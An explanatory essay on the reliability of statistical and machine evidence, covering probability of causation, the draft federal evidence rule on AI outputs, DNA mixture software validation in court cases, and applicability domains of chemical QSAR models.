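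The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins, in papers published from the late 1980s onwards, denied that the excess share is the probability of causation. One of their reasons is that a chemical can make a disease start earlier. Suppose a worker fell ill in year 8 because of the chemical but would otherwise have fallen ill in year 18. The worker would have been a case by year 20 either way, so the illness isn't part of the excess, although the chemical took away ten healthy years. If all 10 of the remaining cases were like this, the chemical contributed to all 30 and the probability of causation was 100%. If it made no difference to any of the 10, the probability was 67%. The totals after 20 years are the same in both situations. Greenland and Robins showed that even the exact dates of onset would not generally determine the probability without assumptions about how the disease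 develops.

The subtraction also gives too low a figure if the chemical prevents the disease in some workers while causing it in others, because the prevented cases offset some of the caused ones. So even with a perfect study, 67% is only a minimum for the average probability of causation among the 30. This matters most when the relative risk is below 2. With 15 cases against 10, the relative risk is 1.5 and the excess share is 33%, but the chemical may have contributed to anywhere from 5 to all 15 cases. A court that dismisses the claim because 33% is less than half is wrongly treating a minimum as an estimate.

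For one worker, the probability could be well below the average. Suppose that half of the workers carry a gene variant and the chemical harms only them. Of the 30 cases, 25 might be carriers, including all 20 excess cases, and the other 5 non-carriers. The probability of causation is then at least 80% for a sick carrier and zero for a sick non-carrier, although both belong to a group with a relative risk of 3. This is the reference class problem again. As with the violence risk scales, the study records only one outcome per person, so no formula can use it to determine what would have happened to that person had their exposure been different.

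In the terms of Faigman and colleagues, a relative risk is framework evidence, and the rule draws a diagnostic conclusion from it without any diagnostic evidence. The Texas Supreme Court required some diagnostic evidence in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), another Bendectin case. Plaintiffs had to show more than a doubling of the risk, but they also had to show that they resembled the people in the studies, with a comparable or larger dose and a similar delay before the illness, and to exclude other plausible causes. These added requirements make the non-carrier less likely to win. They do not help a plaintiff who can cite only a relative risk of 1.5, even if the chemical hastened the illness.

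A court might still defend the threshold as a policy, since it has to decide somehow and a fixed rule treats similar plaintiffs alike. But the results are odd, because the company pays for all 30 cases at a relative risk of 3 and for none at 1.5. Some legal scholars have proposed awarding each plaintiff a share of the damages instead. A 67% share for each of the 30 workers would equal full damages for 20, although that would be too little if the chemical hastened the other 10 cases.

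### Draft Rule 707 on AI evidence

A judge applying Rule 702 can ask the expert how the method was applied, but nobody can cross-examine a program, and a party might offer its output with no expert at all. Furman's example is a facial recognition result presented by a witness who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover such evidence. In August 2025 the committee published a draft Rule 707 for comment. It would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a witness.

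The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new version requires someone offering an AI system's output as evidence to show, among other things, that the output reflects a reliable application of the system's methods to the facts of the case. An expert would ordinarily have to show this, but a judge could rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note advises judges to consider whether the process has been validated in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand", and whether the training data represent the population involved well enough.

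The committee does not specify which similarities count. Suppose a facial recognition program has a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 on passport photographs, and the police use it on a frame from a dim car park camera. A defence lawyer would say that the test images were too different. The prosecution might find a second test on security camera footage, and the two sides would then argue about the lighting, the angle of the face or the suspect's age. The judge would have to decide which of these affect the error rate, which requires knowing how the program performs as each varies.

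The committee also says in the note that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, judges should usually find that its reliability has not been established. An expert could overcome this by describing how the system learned and pointing to validation studies with a low error rate. The tests' similarity to the case then matters more, because a judge who can't follow the reasoning behind a result has little else to connect the average to the case. Even a test on very similar images would leave open whether the operator had loaded the right frame or used the version of the program that the evaluators tested.

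Most public commenters on the 2025 version thought "machine-generated" was too broad, so the revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead. Some wanted a duty to notify the other side, which the committee added. Others wanted requirements separate from Rule 702, though AI evidence would then face different rules depending on whether it was offered with an expert. Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's aims but urged the committee to reject it because the wording would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.

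Commenters also disagreed about whether courts need the rule. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes a letter in which the Justice Department argued that the rule "would serve little purpose", since existing rules already apply to AI evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* records that the group also endorsed the rule, on the ground that parties could otherwise use AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts.

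In May the committee agreed that the revised draft had changed enough to need a new round of public comment, but decided not to start one. Furman explains that it first wanted technology experts and specialists in AI and law to examine the draft at its autumn meeting and help it decide whether any rule was necessary. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee met in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes, the subject of a separate draft rule. The panel included staff from OpenAI and Meta and the digital forensics researcher Hany Farid. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (undated) describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Whatever the committee decides, courts will have to manage without Rule 707 for some time, since according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*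 (2026), no version could take effect until more than three years after May 2026.

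## How do forensic scientists test a method for the conditions of one sample?

A judge who asks whether a validation study resembled the case needs to know which differences between them affect the error rate. Forensic scientists have a list of these differences for DNA mixtures, which are samples containing DNA from two or more people. Mixtures are common on guns and door handles because current methods can detect the few skin cells someone leaves by touching an object.

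A laboratory examines around 15 to 21 places on the genome, called loci, where people vary. Each person has two variants, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent. The alleles appear as peaks on a chart. One person produces at most two peaks at a locus, so seven peaks there suggest at least four people. But the peak count can be too high, because copying the DNA creates small false peaks beside real ones, an effect called stutter. It can also be too low, because an allele from only a few cells may not show up, which is called dropout, or because two people share an allele and their peaks merge.

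Programs such as STRmix and Bullet calculate how well different combinations of people would explain the chart. The analyst first enters N, the number of people who contributed. The program then produces a likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = P(chart | the suspect and N − 1 unknown people) / P(chart | N unknown people).

A ratio of 1,000 means the chart is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. The odds that the suspect contributed also depend on the other evidence. If that evidence alone puts the odds at 1 to 10,000, the DNA raises them to 1 to 10.

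*DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), NIST's review of the science behind these methods, concludes that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio, because the figure depends on the model and its assumptions. So nobody can check the ratio in a particular case against a correct value. The review describes a study in which Greenspoon and colleagues made 152 comparisons between STRmix and a rival program, TrueAllele. In 26% of them, the two ratios differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. For one four-person mixture, STRmix's ratio favoured including a person by about a million to one, while TrueAllele's favoured excluding the same person by about ten million to one. Such conflicts were rare, and Greenspoon and colleagues judged only 14 of the 152 differences likely to affect the conclusion.

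Scientists can, however, mix samples from known people and see how often a program correctly indicates whether a person contributed to the mixture. It is difficult to decide which of those mixtures are relevant to the crime scene sample.

### The factor space

Butler and colleagues use the term factor space for the set of conditions that affect how well a method works. For DNA mixtures, the main conditions are the number of contributors, the amount of DNA, the ratio of the contributors' DNA, how much the DNA has degraded, and how many alleles the contributors share. The laboratory's equipment and settings also matter.

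An overall accuracy figure averages across this range of conditions. The review calls it "inappropriate to transfer any global reliability statements to a specific case". Anyone assessing a case needs validation data from known samples of similar complexity. This helps specify, in scientific terms, the legal requirement that a method be valid as applied.

The requirement is hard to meet in full. Suppose a laboratory distinguishes four numbers of contributors, four amounts of DNA, five mixture ratios, three levels of degradation and three levels of allele sharing, which makes 720 combinations. The FBI's published validation of STRmix used 277 mixtures, too few for even one per combination. The largest compilation discussed here is *Internal validation of STRmix™* (2018), by Bright, Richards and colleagues, who include the program's developers. It covers 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories,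 which would average about four per combination. If a method gets all four right, its true error rate for that combination could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

Real test samples are also spread unevenly across conditions. The laboratories judged only 98 of the 2,825 mixtures to have five contributors, and those 98 came from 14 different groups of people. Diluting the same people's DNA in different ways repeats the same pattern of shared alleles, so the 98 mixtures provide less evidence than 98 independent tests would.

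Butler and colleagues found that analysts' proficiency tests mostly use easy samples, either DNA from one person or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA. A perfect record on these tests is weak evidence that an analyst can correctly interpret a four-person mixture from a gun's trigger. The reviewers also found that laboratories publish too little of their validation data for outsiders to judge how reliable the methods are. Several laboratories offered to show NIST their data privately, but the reviewers declined because the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

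### Arguing from harder samples

If no tested sample closely matches the one in the case, a laboratory can point to good results on harder samples. Someone who can read the bottom line of an eye chart can presumably read the line above it. For DNA, this reasoning holds only if the error rate never falls as any factor gets worse, and the test sample is at least as difficult as the case sample on every factor that matters. A test sample with less DNA but fewer contributors than the case sample doesn't qualify, because having fewer contributors makes it easier in that respect.

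An appeals court accepted an argument of this kind in 2021. Police had found a pistol in a chest belonging to the roommate of Daniel Gissantaner, a convicted felon. An analyst judged that the DNA on the pistol came from three people. The program STRmix attributed 68% of the DNA to one person, 25% to another and 7% to a third, and gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million for Gissantaner being the third. The third person's share was about 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram), or eight or nine cells. The trial judge excluded the result, mainly because of doubts about whether the Michigan State Police laboratory had validated STRmix for such small contributions.

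The appeals court reversed that ruling in *United States v. Gissantaner* (Sutton, 2021). The laboratory had tested one mixture in which the smallest contributor supplied 4% of the DNA and another in which the smallest contributor supplied 26 picograms. The first was harder than the case sample in the contributor's share of the DNA and the second in the amount, but the court didn't say how either compared on the other measure. The laboratory had also tested a mixture in which a contributor supplied 3.2% of the DNA, or 32 picograms, which was harder than the case sample on both measures.

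The laboratory's supplementary data showed that it had run such tests but omitted the likelihood ratios and false-positive rates, so the data gave little indication of how well the method had performed. Sutton treated the omission as a matter for cross-examination, and noted that the government had offered more data but the trial judge had declined it. The opinion also cited a study in which STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of 300,000 people known not to have contributed. That aggregate result can't replace the missing figures for small contributions.

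Sutton found it puzzling that anyone would trust STRmix's estimate that the third person supplied 7% of the DNA, but not its identification of that person. However, a program could be good at estimating shares and worse at identifying people from eight or nine cells.

The evidence broadly supports a steady rise in difficulty for true contributors. Bright and colleagues found that these contributors' likelihood ratios fell towards 1 as the amount of DNA fell and the number of contributors rose. They describe such samples as less informative but not less reliable, because a ratio near 1 gives a court little information but doesn't point to the wrong person.

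False inclusions followed a less regular pattern. The researchers compared each mixture with 10,000 simulated people who had not contributed, and 20 of these comparisons gave ratios above 10,000. Eleven of the 20 came from three-person mixtures and six from four-person mixtures, although the study had almost as many four-person mixtures. One reason may be that clearer samples give larger ratios in general, including the occasional large ratio for someone who matches by chance. With only 20 cases, the difference could also be due to chance. A laboratory that argues from results on harder samples has to say which error it means, because a sample that makes true contributors harder to detect does not necessarily make false inclusions more common.

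### A sample that may have been outside the tested range

In January 2020, police in San Diego stopped a car, found a handgun, and charged a passenger, Francisco Ortiz, with possessing it. The police laboratory's analyst, Adam Dutra, concluded that five people had left DNA on the gun, and STRmix gave a ratio of 542 million for Ortiz. The laboratory had validated STRmix for up to five contributors, and its manual classed samples with six or more as unsuitable for comparison.

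In *United States v. Ortiz*, the defendant accepted that STRmix worked for mixtures of DNA from five people but argued that the gun had DNA from at least six. Curiel (2024) excluded the result after three days of hearings. Five people can produce at most 10 alleles at a locus, and the defence expert, Dan Krane, counted 12 peaks at several loci. Dutra attributed one of the extra peaks to stutter and another to a different kind of instrument error. He testified that five was his best estimate but that he couldn't be certain it wasn't six.

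Other facts suggested that some alleles might be missing from the chart. The swab yielded 450 picograms of DNA, less than the recommended 500, and each of three runs through the instrument removed about 15% of the sample. Nobody had told Dutra about two of the other people in the car, a mother and daughter, who share at least one allele at every locus. If both had touched the gun, there could have been an eleventh allele, and so a sixth person, even where the chart showed ten peaks.

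Curiel also relied on how often analysts miscount contributors. Among the 2,825 mixtures, laboratories got the number of contributors wrong in 64% of the five-person samples and all of the six-person samples, always by counting too few. In a separate study of 134 analysts, only 5% correctly identified the five-person mixtures, and none gave exactly six for the six-person mixture.

The 64% is the share of five-person samples that laboratories took for something smaller, usually four. It is not the chance that a sample an analyst calls five has some other number of contributors. Judging Dutra's count requires knowing how many of the samples that analysts call five really have six. The published totals allow a rough estimate. Laboratories correctly called about 66 of the 182 five-person samples five. They called 98 samples five in total, so about 32 of those calls were wrong. If nobody overcounted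 a smaller mixture, all 32 samples had six contributors, which is about a third of the samples called five.

That one-third figure depends on the study's mix of samples, which included almost three times as many five-person as six-person mixtures. Of the six-person mixtures, 49% (32 of 65) were called five-person, as were 36% of the five-person mixtures. If the two types were equally common on guns, 58% of the mixtures called five-person would have six contributors (0.49/(0.49 + 0.36)). If five-person mixtures were ten times as common, the figure would be 12%. Nobody knows the actual ratio for guns found in shared cars. All 65 six-person mixtures also came from one laboratory, so even the 49% may not hold in San Diego.

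The miscount rates alone therefore couldn't show whether this sample had five contributors or six. Curiel drew a similar distinction when the government cited *United States v. Lewis* (2020), where a court admitted an STRmix result from a laboratory that miscounted 55% to 65% of the time. Apart from those general rates, there was little sign that anyone had miscounted the sample in *Lewis*, whereas in *Ortiz* there were also the 12 peaks, the small amount of DNA and the two relatives. The evidence about the relatives was the weakest, since nobody had shown that either woman touched the gun.

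### Would a miscount have mattered?

The government also argued that STRmix would still be reliable even if there were six contributors, because undercounting tends to favour the suspect. Bright and colleagues had found that undercounting usually has little effect or leads the program to exclude true contributors. If so, an undercount would have made the ratio of 542 million too low, if anything.

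Curiel refused to extend this finding to six-person samples, citing the "analytical gap" from *Joiner*. The FBI had deliberately undercounted only three samples, each with three contributors. In the San Diego laboratory's own tests, undercounting five-person mixtures had produced several false inclusions. The pattern from smaller mixtures had failed to hold in larger ones, which is a reason not to extend it further. The laboratory's policy of rejecting six-person samples also counted against the government, because analysts could have run those samples as if they had five contributors if the number made no difference.

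The opinion goes too far, however, in saying that none of the studies looked at the effect of a miscount on six-person mixtures. The 2018 study did, although that was not its aim. Laboratories undercounted the contributors to all 65 of its six-person mixtures, and the researchers used the wrong number when they compared each mixture with 10,000 simulated non-contributors. The highest ratio for any non-contributor was 11,188, about 48,000 times smaller than the ratio for Ortiz. In San Diego's tests, the highest ratio for a false inclusion after an undercount was 539.

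These results make it less likely that a miscount alone produced the ratio of 542 million, but they are still weak evidence about this gun. The 65 mixtures came from one laboratory, and the study's one family group appeared only in three- and four-person mixtures. The study's comparisons, about 650,000, were also far too few to show how often the wrong person gets a ratio in the hundreds of millions.

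Mathematics can fill that gap only if the model is right. Averaged over all the charts that unknown people might produce, the likelihood ratio is

Σ P(chart | H₂) × P(chart | H₁)/P(chart | H₂) = Σ P(chart | H₁) = 1,

where H₁ is the hypothesis that the suspect contributed and H₂ the hypothesis that only unknown people did. Since ratios can't be negative, a ratio of x or more can occur at most 1/x of the time when H₂ is true. Otherwise the average would exceed 1. For 542 million, that is less than two in a billion. But both probabilities in Ortiz's ratio assumed five contributors. If there were six, the program calculated them from the wrong model and the limit no longer applies. The size of the ratio can't show that the assumption behind it was correct.

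### When should a jury decide?

In *Gissantaner*, the court let the jury decide most disputes about how the laboratory had applied STRmix. Curiel accepted this as the general rule, except for errors that undermine the basis for relying on the method at all. The number of contributors fell within the exception because every STRmix calculation depends on it and nobody had validated the program for six contributors.

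The two cases also involved different disputes. In Gissantaner's appeal, the argument was about how well the program performed within a range that the laboratory said it had tested. The appeal didn't depend on whether the sample had three contributors, and the laboratory could point to tests with smaller contributions than the one on the pistol. In *Ortiz*, the parties disagreed about whether the sample was in the tested range.

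Curiel did not think the jury should decide whether the sample had five contributors or six, although juries often choose between experts, because neither expert had considered the mother and daughter and the jurors would have to guess what difference they made. Jurors who decided on six would also have to ignore a figure of 542 million that they had already heard. For these reasons the judge would have excluded the evidence even if it had met Rule 702, under a separate rule that lets judges keep out evidence likely to mislead.

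Orrick (2019) had reached a similar result in *United States v. Williams*, which concerned DNA from the door handle of a rental car in which two men were shot dead in 2008. A private laboratory had validated Bullet for up to four contributors. Its analyst counted seven alleles at two loci, decided that four people had contributed, and obtained a ratio of 270,000 for the defendant Reginald Elmore. But in its validation study, the laboratory had undercounted the contributors to every five-person mixture. Its director had also reported in 2012 that the handle had DNA from at least five people, and he withdrew that conclusion only after Elmore challenged the new result.

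The analyst then ran Bullet again, assuming five contributors, and got a ratio of about 60,000. Either ratio would strongly support the prosecution, but Orrick gave the second no weight because the laboratory had never validated Bullet for five contributors. He suggested that if the laboratory had been able to recognise five-person mixtures and had validated Bullet for them, the government might have presented both ratios and left the jury to consider the remaining doubts. That would be a sensible way to handle an uncertain number of contributors, and it requires a laboratory to validate its program on samples beyond those it expects to accept.

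Signature Science, a company whose laboratory took part, summarises an exercise in which 174 participants used STRmix on the same two DNA mixtures. For the mixture with little DNA, the likelihood ratios ranged from 20,000 to 8 million, and five participants found the comparison inconclusive or excluded the person. The largest source of disagreement was that participants assumed different numbers of contributors.

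A validation study covers a particular case only if someone has shown that the case falls within the range the study tested. In *Ortiz* and *Williams*, that step depended on an analyst's count of the people in the mixture, and such counts had a much worse record than the software they were meant to support. A laboratory could reduce the problem by testing the whole procedure. It would give analysts mixtures of four to seven people without saying how many people each contained, let them reject mixtures they thought unsuitable, and report how often the final ratios pointed to the wrong person. The error rate would then include errors from samples that analysts should have rejected.

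### Voices and fingerprints

Forensic voice comparison is used to assess whether two recordings are of the same speaker, and its methods can be tested under conditions like those of a particular case. In *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (2021), Geoffrey Stewart Morrison and other researchers and practitioners recommend validating a system under conditions that reflect those of the case, with speakers from the relevant population. Morrison and Ewald Enzinger had earlier run an exercise modelled on a case in which one recording was a telephone call to a call centre with office noise in the background, and the other was a police interview in an echoing room. They gave several research groups recordings of many other speakers with the same mismatch in recording conditions.

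A common measure of the results is the log-likelihood-ratio cost. Each pair of recordings gets a penalty: log₂(1 + 1/LR) if the speaker is the same, and log₂(1 + LR) if the speakers are different. The score is the mean of the average penalty for same-speaker pairs and the average penalty for different-speaker pairs. A system that always gives a ratio of 1, and so provides no information, scores 1. For a same-speaker pair, the penalty is only 0.01 for a ratio of 100 but 6.7 for a ratio of 1/100, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many good answers. A system might score 0.1 on studio recordings and 0.7 on telephone calls, and only the second score would be much help in judging it for the call-centre case.

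Testers who build a new test for each case don't have to infer how well the method works from results under harder or easier conditions. But this costs more, and they must still choose which conditions to reproduce. They might match the telephone line and the background noise, for example, but overlook that the caller was shouting.

A third approach, used in fingerprint research, is to predict the error rate from the prints themselves. Philip Kellman and colleagues (2014) asked 56 examiners to decide whether pairs of prints came from the same finger. The examiners were right about 91% of the time, but some pairs were far harder than others. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict each pair's difficulty from features such as contrast, print area and ridge clarity. The model predicted difficulty reasonably well, including for pairs not used to fit it.

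With such a model, a court could hear an estimated error rate for pairs like the one in the case. For a smudged partial print, that might be 25% instead of the 9% average. A computer can measure the contrast and area, so finding which tested pairs it resembles requires less judgement than counting contributors to a mixture. The study's percentages wouldn't apply to casework, though, because the examiners had only three minutes per pair and, unlike in practice, couldn't answer "inconclusive". The model will also give a figure for a print unlike any in the study, such as one left in blood on rough wood, and the court couldn't tell from the figure that the study hadn't tested similar prints.

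## How do chemists decide whether a model applies to a new compound?

Chemists use models to predict what a compound does from its structure. Like the model of fingerprint difficulty, these models return an answer even for unfamiliar inputs. Regulators therefore expect each model to have a defined applicability domain, the range of inputs for which its predictions should be about as reliable as its validation suggests.

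Chemists call the models quantitative structure-activity relationships, or QSARs. A QSAR represents a compound by numbers known as descriptors, such as its molecular weight, and relates them to a measured property, such as toxicity. Guidance from the OECD (2007), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, includes a simple example for fish. Its only descriptor is log Kow, which measures how much more readily a compound dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. A straight line through the data for 86 chemicals gives

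log LC50 = −0.723 × log Kow − 2.159,

where LC50 is the concentration, in moles per litre, that kills half the fish. For a compound with a log Kow of 2, the formula gives −3.6, or about a quarter of a thousandth of a mole per litre. The formula also gives an answer for a log Kow of 10, or for a pesticide that kills fish by a mechanism none of the 86 chemicals share.

### A valid model can still give an unacceptable prediction

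Member countries of the OECD (2004) agreed on principles for regulatory use, under which a QSAR should have a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, appropriate measures of fit and predictive performance, and, if possible, a mechanistic interpretation. The notes to the principles explain that a domain is necessary because QSARs are "reductionist models". Each one leaves out most of chemistry, so it can work only for certain structures, properties and mechanisms. EU law lets companies submit a QSAR result in place of a test only if the substance falls within the model's domain and other conditions are met, according to REACHOnline's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)*.

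The OECD's 2007 guidance illustrates the idea with alcohols. Someone who knows the narcotic effects of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol can predict the effect of pentanol from its molecular weight, which lies between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol is lighter than all five and octanol is heavier, so both fall outside the domain, even though they are also alcohols.

The guidance adds that there is "no absolute boundary" between reliable and unreliable predictions. A wider domain covers more compounds but includes more poor predictions. A developer can therefore improve a model's reported accuracy by narrowing its domain, so the accuracy means little unless readers also know how many compounds the domain excludes.

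Regulators learned from using QSARs that a valid model can still produce predictions they can't accept. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore sets separate principles for assessing individual predictions, much as PCAST distinguished a forensic method's validity from its validity as applied. The input must be correct, the substance must lie within the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the outcome must suit the regulatory purpose.

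One way the assessor judges reliability is to check how well the model predicts similar substances for which good measurements exist, preferably ones outside its training data. This is, in effect, a local error rate. Suppose a model is right about 90% of compounds but wrong about four of the six tested compounds most similar to the new one. The model may still be valid, but the assessor has good reason to reject its prediction for the new compound.

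A substance may lie outside a model's domain only because nobody had data on similar substances when the developer built the model. If later measurements show that the model predicts those similar substances well, the OECD allows this to make the prediction more credible. It also observes that a thorough check of one prediction may be more informative than checking whether the substance falls within the general domain.

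A reliable prediction may still be useless for a particular decision. In the OECD's example, a model predicts a water solubility of 0.09 mg per litre with high uncertainty, and the decision depends on whether the true solubility is above or below 0.10. A prediction of 5 mg per litre might settle the question even if it were just as uncertain.

### The main domain checks

A domain check tests whether a compound lies inside the model's domain, and it can be wrong. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a paper on a chemistry software library, lists 11 such checks. Most compare the new compound's descriptors with those of the compounds in the training data.

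The simplest check is whether each of the compound's descriptors falls between the lowest and highest values in the training data. With two or more descriptors, this can admit combinations that nobody has tested. If all the training compounds are either light and water-soluble or heavy and oily, a light, oily compound will pass. A stricter check is whether the compound falls inside the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training compounds. The hull can still contain empty space. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training points arranged in a ring, whose hull includes the empty middle.

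Leverage measures how far a compound lies from the centre of the training data. For a straight-line model with one descriptor x, the formula is

h = 1/n + (x − mean)²/Sxx,

where n is the number of training compounds and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from the mean. Suppose a chemist has 20 compounds with a mean log Kow of 3 and an Sxx of 40. A new compound at x = 4 has a leverage of 1/20 + 1/40, or 0.075. One at x = 8 has a leverage of 1/20 + 25/40, or 0.675. The usual cutoff is 3(p + 1)/n, where p is the number of descriptors. Here it is 0.3, so the second compound is well outside. The average leverage of the training compounds is always (p + 1)/n, so the rule excludes anything with more than three times the average.

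If the straight-line relationship holds everywhere and measurements scatter around it with standard deviation s, the error in predicting a new compound has a standard deviation of s√(1 + h). That is 1.04s at x = 4 and 1.29s at x = 8, so errors should be only about 25% larger for the compound far outside the domain. The greater danger is that the relationship changes somewhere between 4 and 8, which leverage can't detect. The OECD reports such a change in a family of aldehydes. Molecules with more than ten carbon atoms act by a different mechanism, and the link between log Kow and toxicity seen in the smaller ones no longer holds.

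Leverage also does not detect gaps near the centre of the training data. Suppose ten of the 20 compounds have a log Kow of 1.59 and the other ten have 4.41. The mean is still 3 and Sxx is still 40. A new compound at x = 3 then has the lowest possible leverage, 0.05, although no training compound is within 1.4 log units of it.

Two other checks would notice the gap. One measures the distance to the nearest training compound, or the average distance to the nearest few. The other is a density estimate, which places a small hump over each training compound and adds up the humps. Schultz and colleagues turn the density into a dissimilarity score,

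d = 1 − (density at the new compound)/(highest density at any training compound),

which is 0 where the training data are densest and 1 where there are none within reach. The table applies the checks to the example, with humps that extend one unit of log Kow to each side.

| New compound | Within the range 1.59 to 4.41? | Leverage (cutoff 0.3) | Distance to nearest compound | Dissimilarity d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
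| x = 3 | Yes | 0.05 | 1.41 | 1 |
| x = 4 | Yes | 0.075 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| x = 8 | No | 0.675 | 3.59 | 1 |

All the checks accept the compound at 4 and flag the one at 8, but they give different results for the compound at 3, which the density check rejects. If the true relationship is a straight line, that rejection is a mistake, because the prediction at 3 will be among the model's best. If the two groups of compounds act by different mechanisms, the rejection is correct. Chemists can't tell which is true from the descriptor values alone.

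The last check is to train several models on different random samples of the data, forming an ensemble, and compare their predictions for the new compound. If the predicted values of log LC50 are all close to −3.6, the data largely determine the answer. If they range from −2 to −5, small changes in the training data would have produced a very different prediction. As with the two models of X-ray errors, agreement doesn't prove that the predictions are right.

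### Which checks best track the actual error?

On average, ensemble disagreement performs best. Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, sorted test items from most to least trustworthy according to each check, then measured what share a user could accept before the average error rose above a fixed limit. Averaged over five datasets and several types of regression model, the share was 62% for ensemble disagreement, 48% for leverage and 46% for the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

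The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. On Californian house prices, leverage allowed 68% and ensemble disagreement 48%. On the energy efficiency of buildings, leverage allowed 27% and ensemble disagreement 75%. The other datasets covered Boston house prices, abalone and red wine, so the comparison included no toxicity data. Khurshid and colleagues chose the error limit by rule of thumb.

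They also tested a Bayesian neural network, which produces a spread of predictions for each item. A user could accept 68% of items when using this spread to judge the network's own predictions, but 45% when using it to judge predictions by other models. This helps explain why ensembles do well, since their disagreement reflects the model making the prediction, while distance reflects only the data. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) notes that distances measure how far an input has shifted from the training data and usually need recalibration before they can serve as estimates of error.

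Density estimates work well for groups of items but less well for single ones. Schultz and colleagues tested theirs on four materials datasets and a synthetic one, with four types of model each, for 20 combinations. They held out both random items and whole clusters, so that many test items were unlike the training data. They then sorted the test items into ten groups by dissimilarity and checked whether the model's error in each group was smaller than the error from always guessing the average. In 16 of the 20 combinations, a single dissimilarity cutoff perfectly separated the groups where the model beat this baseline from those where it didn't. They warn that the grouping and the choice of cutoff may have made this result look better than it should.

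The reported F1 scores for single items range from 0.65 to 0.95. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted items that deserve acceptance, with recall, the share of deserving items that the check accepts. A check can score 0.77 just by accepting everything, if 62% of the items are deserving. This happened with two of the models for superconductors. In seven of the 20 combinations, the cutoff with the best F1 had a recall of 1.00 and a precision no higher than the share of deserving items in the data, so the check was rejecting almost nothing. A stricter cutoff would have made the check useful, but it would also have rejected some good predictions.

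The bar for acceptance was also low, since a prediction only had to beat guessing the average. When Schultz and colleagues cut the permitted error to a quarter for one model on the synthetic data, 97% of the accepted items still met it, but only 19% did when they cut it to a hundredth. The density check could separate useful predictions from useless ones, but it couldn't pick out the extremely accurate ones.

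In *ToxLens*, Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026) tested a model on 11 toxicity endpoints and sorted the test molecules into quarters by their similarity to the closest training molecule. Overall, the chance that the model ranked a random toxic compound above a random non-toxic one (0.50 for guessing) rose from 0.77 in the least similar quarter to 0.86 in the most similar. For binding to part of the oestrogen receptor, it rose from 0.71 to 0.96. For the Ames test, which looks for mutations in bacteria, it barely depended on similarity. Strømme and colleagues caution against treating the overall trend as a rule for how reliable each molecule's prediction is.

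Most comparisons of uncertainty methods find no single best one. *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) reported that no method it tested consistently ranked predictions well by their error. Some later models do better on their own task. In *Data-Driven Approach to the Design of Complexing Agents for Trivalent Transuranium Elements*, Karpov, Pikulin and colleagues (2025) had a model estimate the uncertainty of its predictions of how strongly compounds bind to metals, and these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the model's errors. But in *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the benefit of discarding the most uncertain predictions varied widely by property, with an average error reduction of 0.45 for a molecule's dipole moment and 0.10 for its lipophilicity,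 the tendency to dissolve in fats.

Ensembles may also lose their advantage on unfamiliar compounds, where a domain check matters most. *Polymer Genome in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which Tang and colleagues compared nine methods on four polymer properties. Ensembles were generally robust on polymers like those in the training data, while Bayesian and boosting-based methods did better in some tests on unfamiliar ones.

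Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, ran a much larger comparison of 11 methods on 22 datasets on drug toxicity and how the body absorbs and processes drugs. They scored the accuracy of the predictions and the quality of the stated probabilities and intervals. An ensemble of neural networks had the best average rank on all three measures, though not by enough to separate it from the other ensembles. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, ranked first on the most datasets for two of the measures, but its accuracy ranked anywhere from first to last. The leader on a single test split matched the leader in the full comparison only 20% to 39% of the time, depending on the measure.

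An ensemble is therefore a sensible default for a chemist with no other information. A chemist who needs to predict one property should compare the methods on that property, using several splits of the data, because the method with the best average may be a poor choice for it.

### When similar compounds behave differently

Most domain checks assume that similar compounds have similar effects. This assumption fails at what chemists call an activity cliff, where a small change in structure causes a large change in effect. The OECD's guidance describes several examples, including acrolein. It is the first member of a family of aldehydes whose toxicity rises steadily with log Kow, but it is considerably more toxic than that trend predicts.

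In another example, simple esters, a common class of organic compounds, have a mild narcotic effect on fish. Adding a halogen such as chlorine to a plain hydrocarbon chain doesn't change how the hydrocarbon acts. But if the halogen is on the carbon next to an ester's carbonyl group, the molecule reacts with the large molecules in the fish's cells and becomes drastically more toxic. Some software checks whether a new molecule is within a model's domain by splitting it into fragments and looking for each one in the training data. If the fragments are small enough, the software will find both the halogen and the ester and won't flag the molecule. An ensemble may not help either, because none of its members was trained on molecules with that combination.

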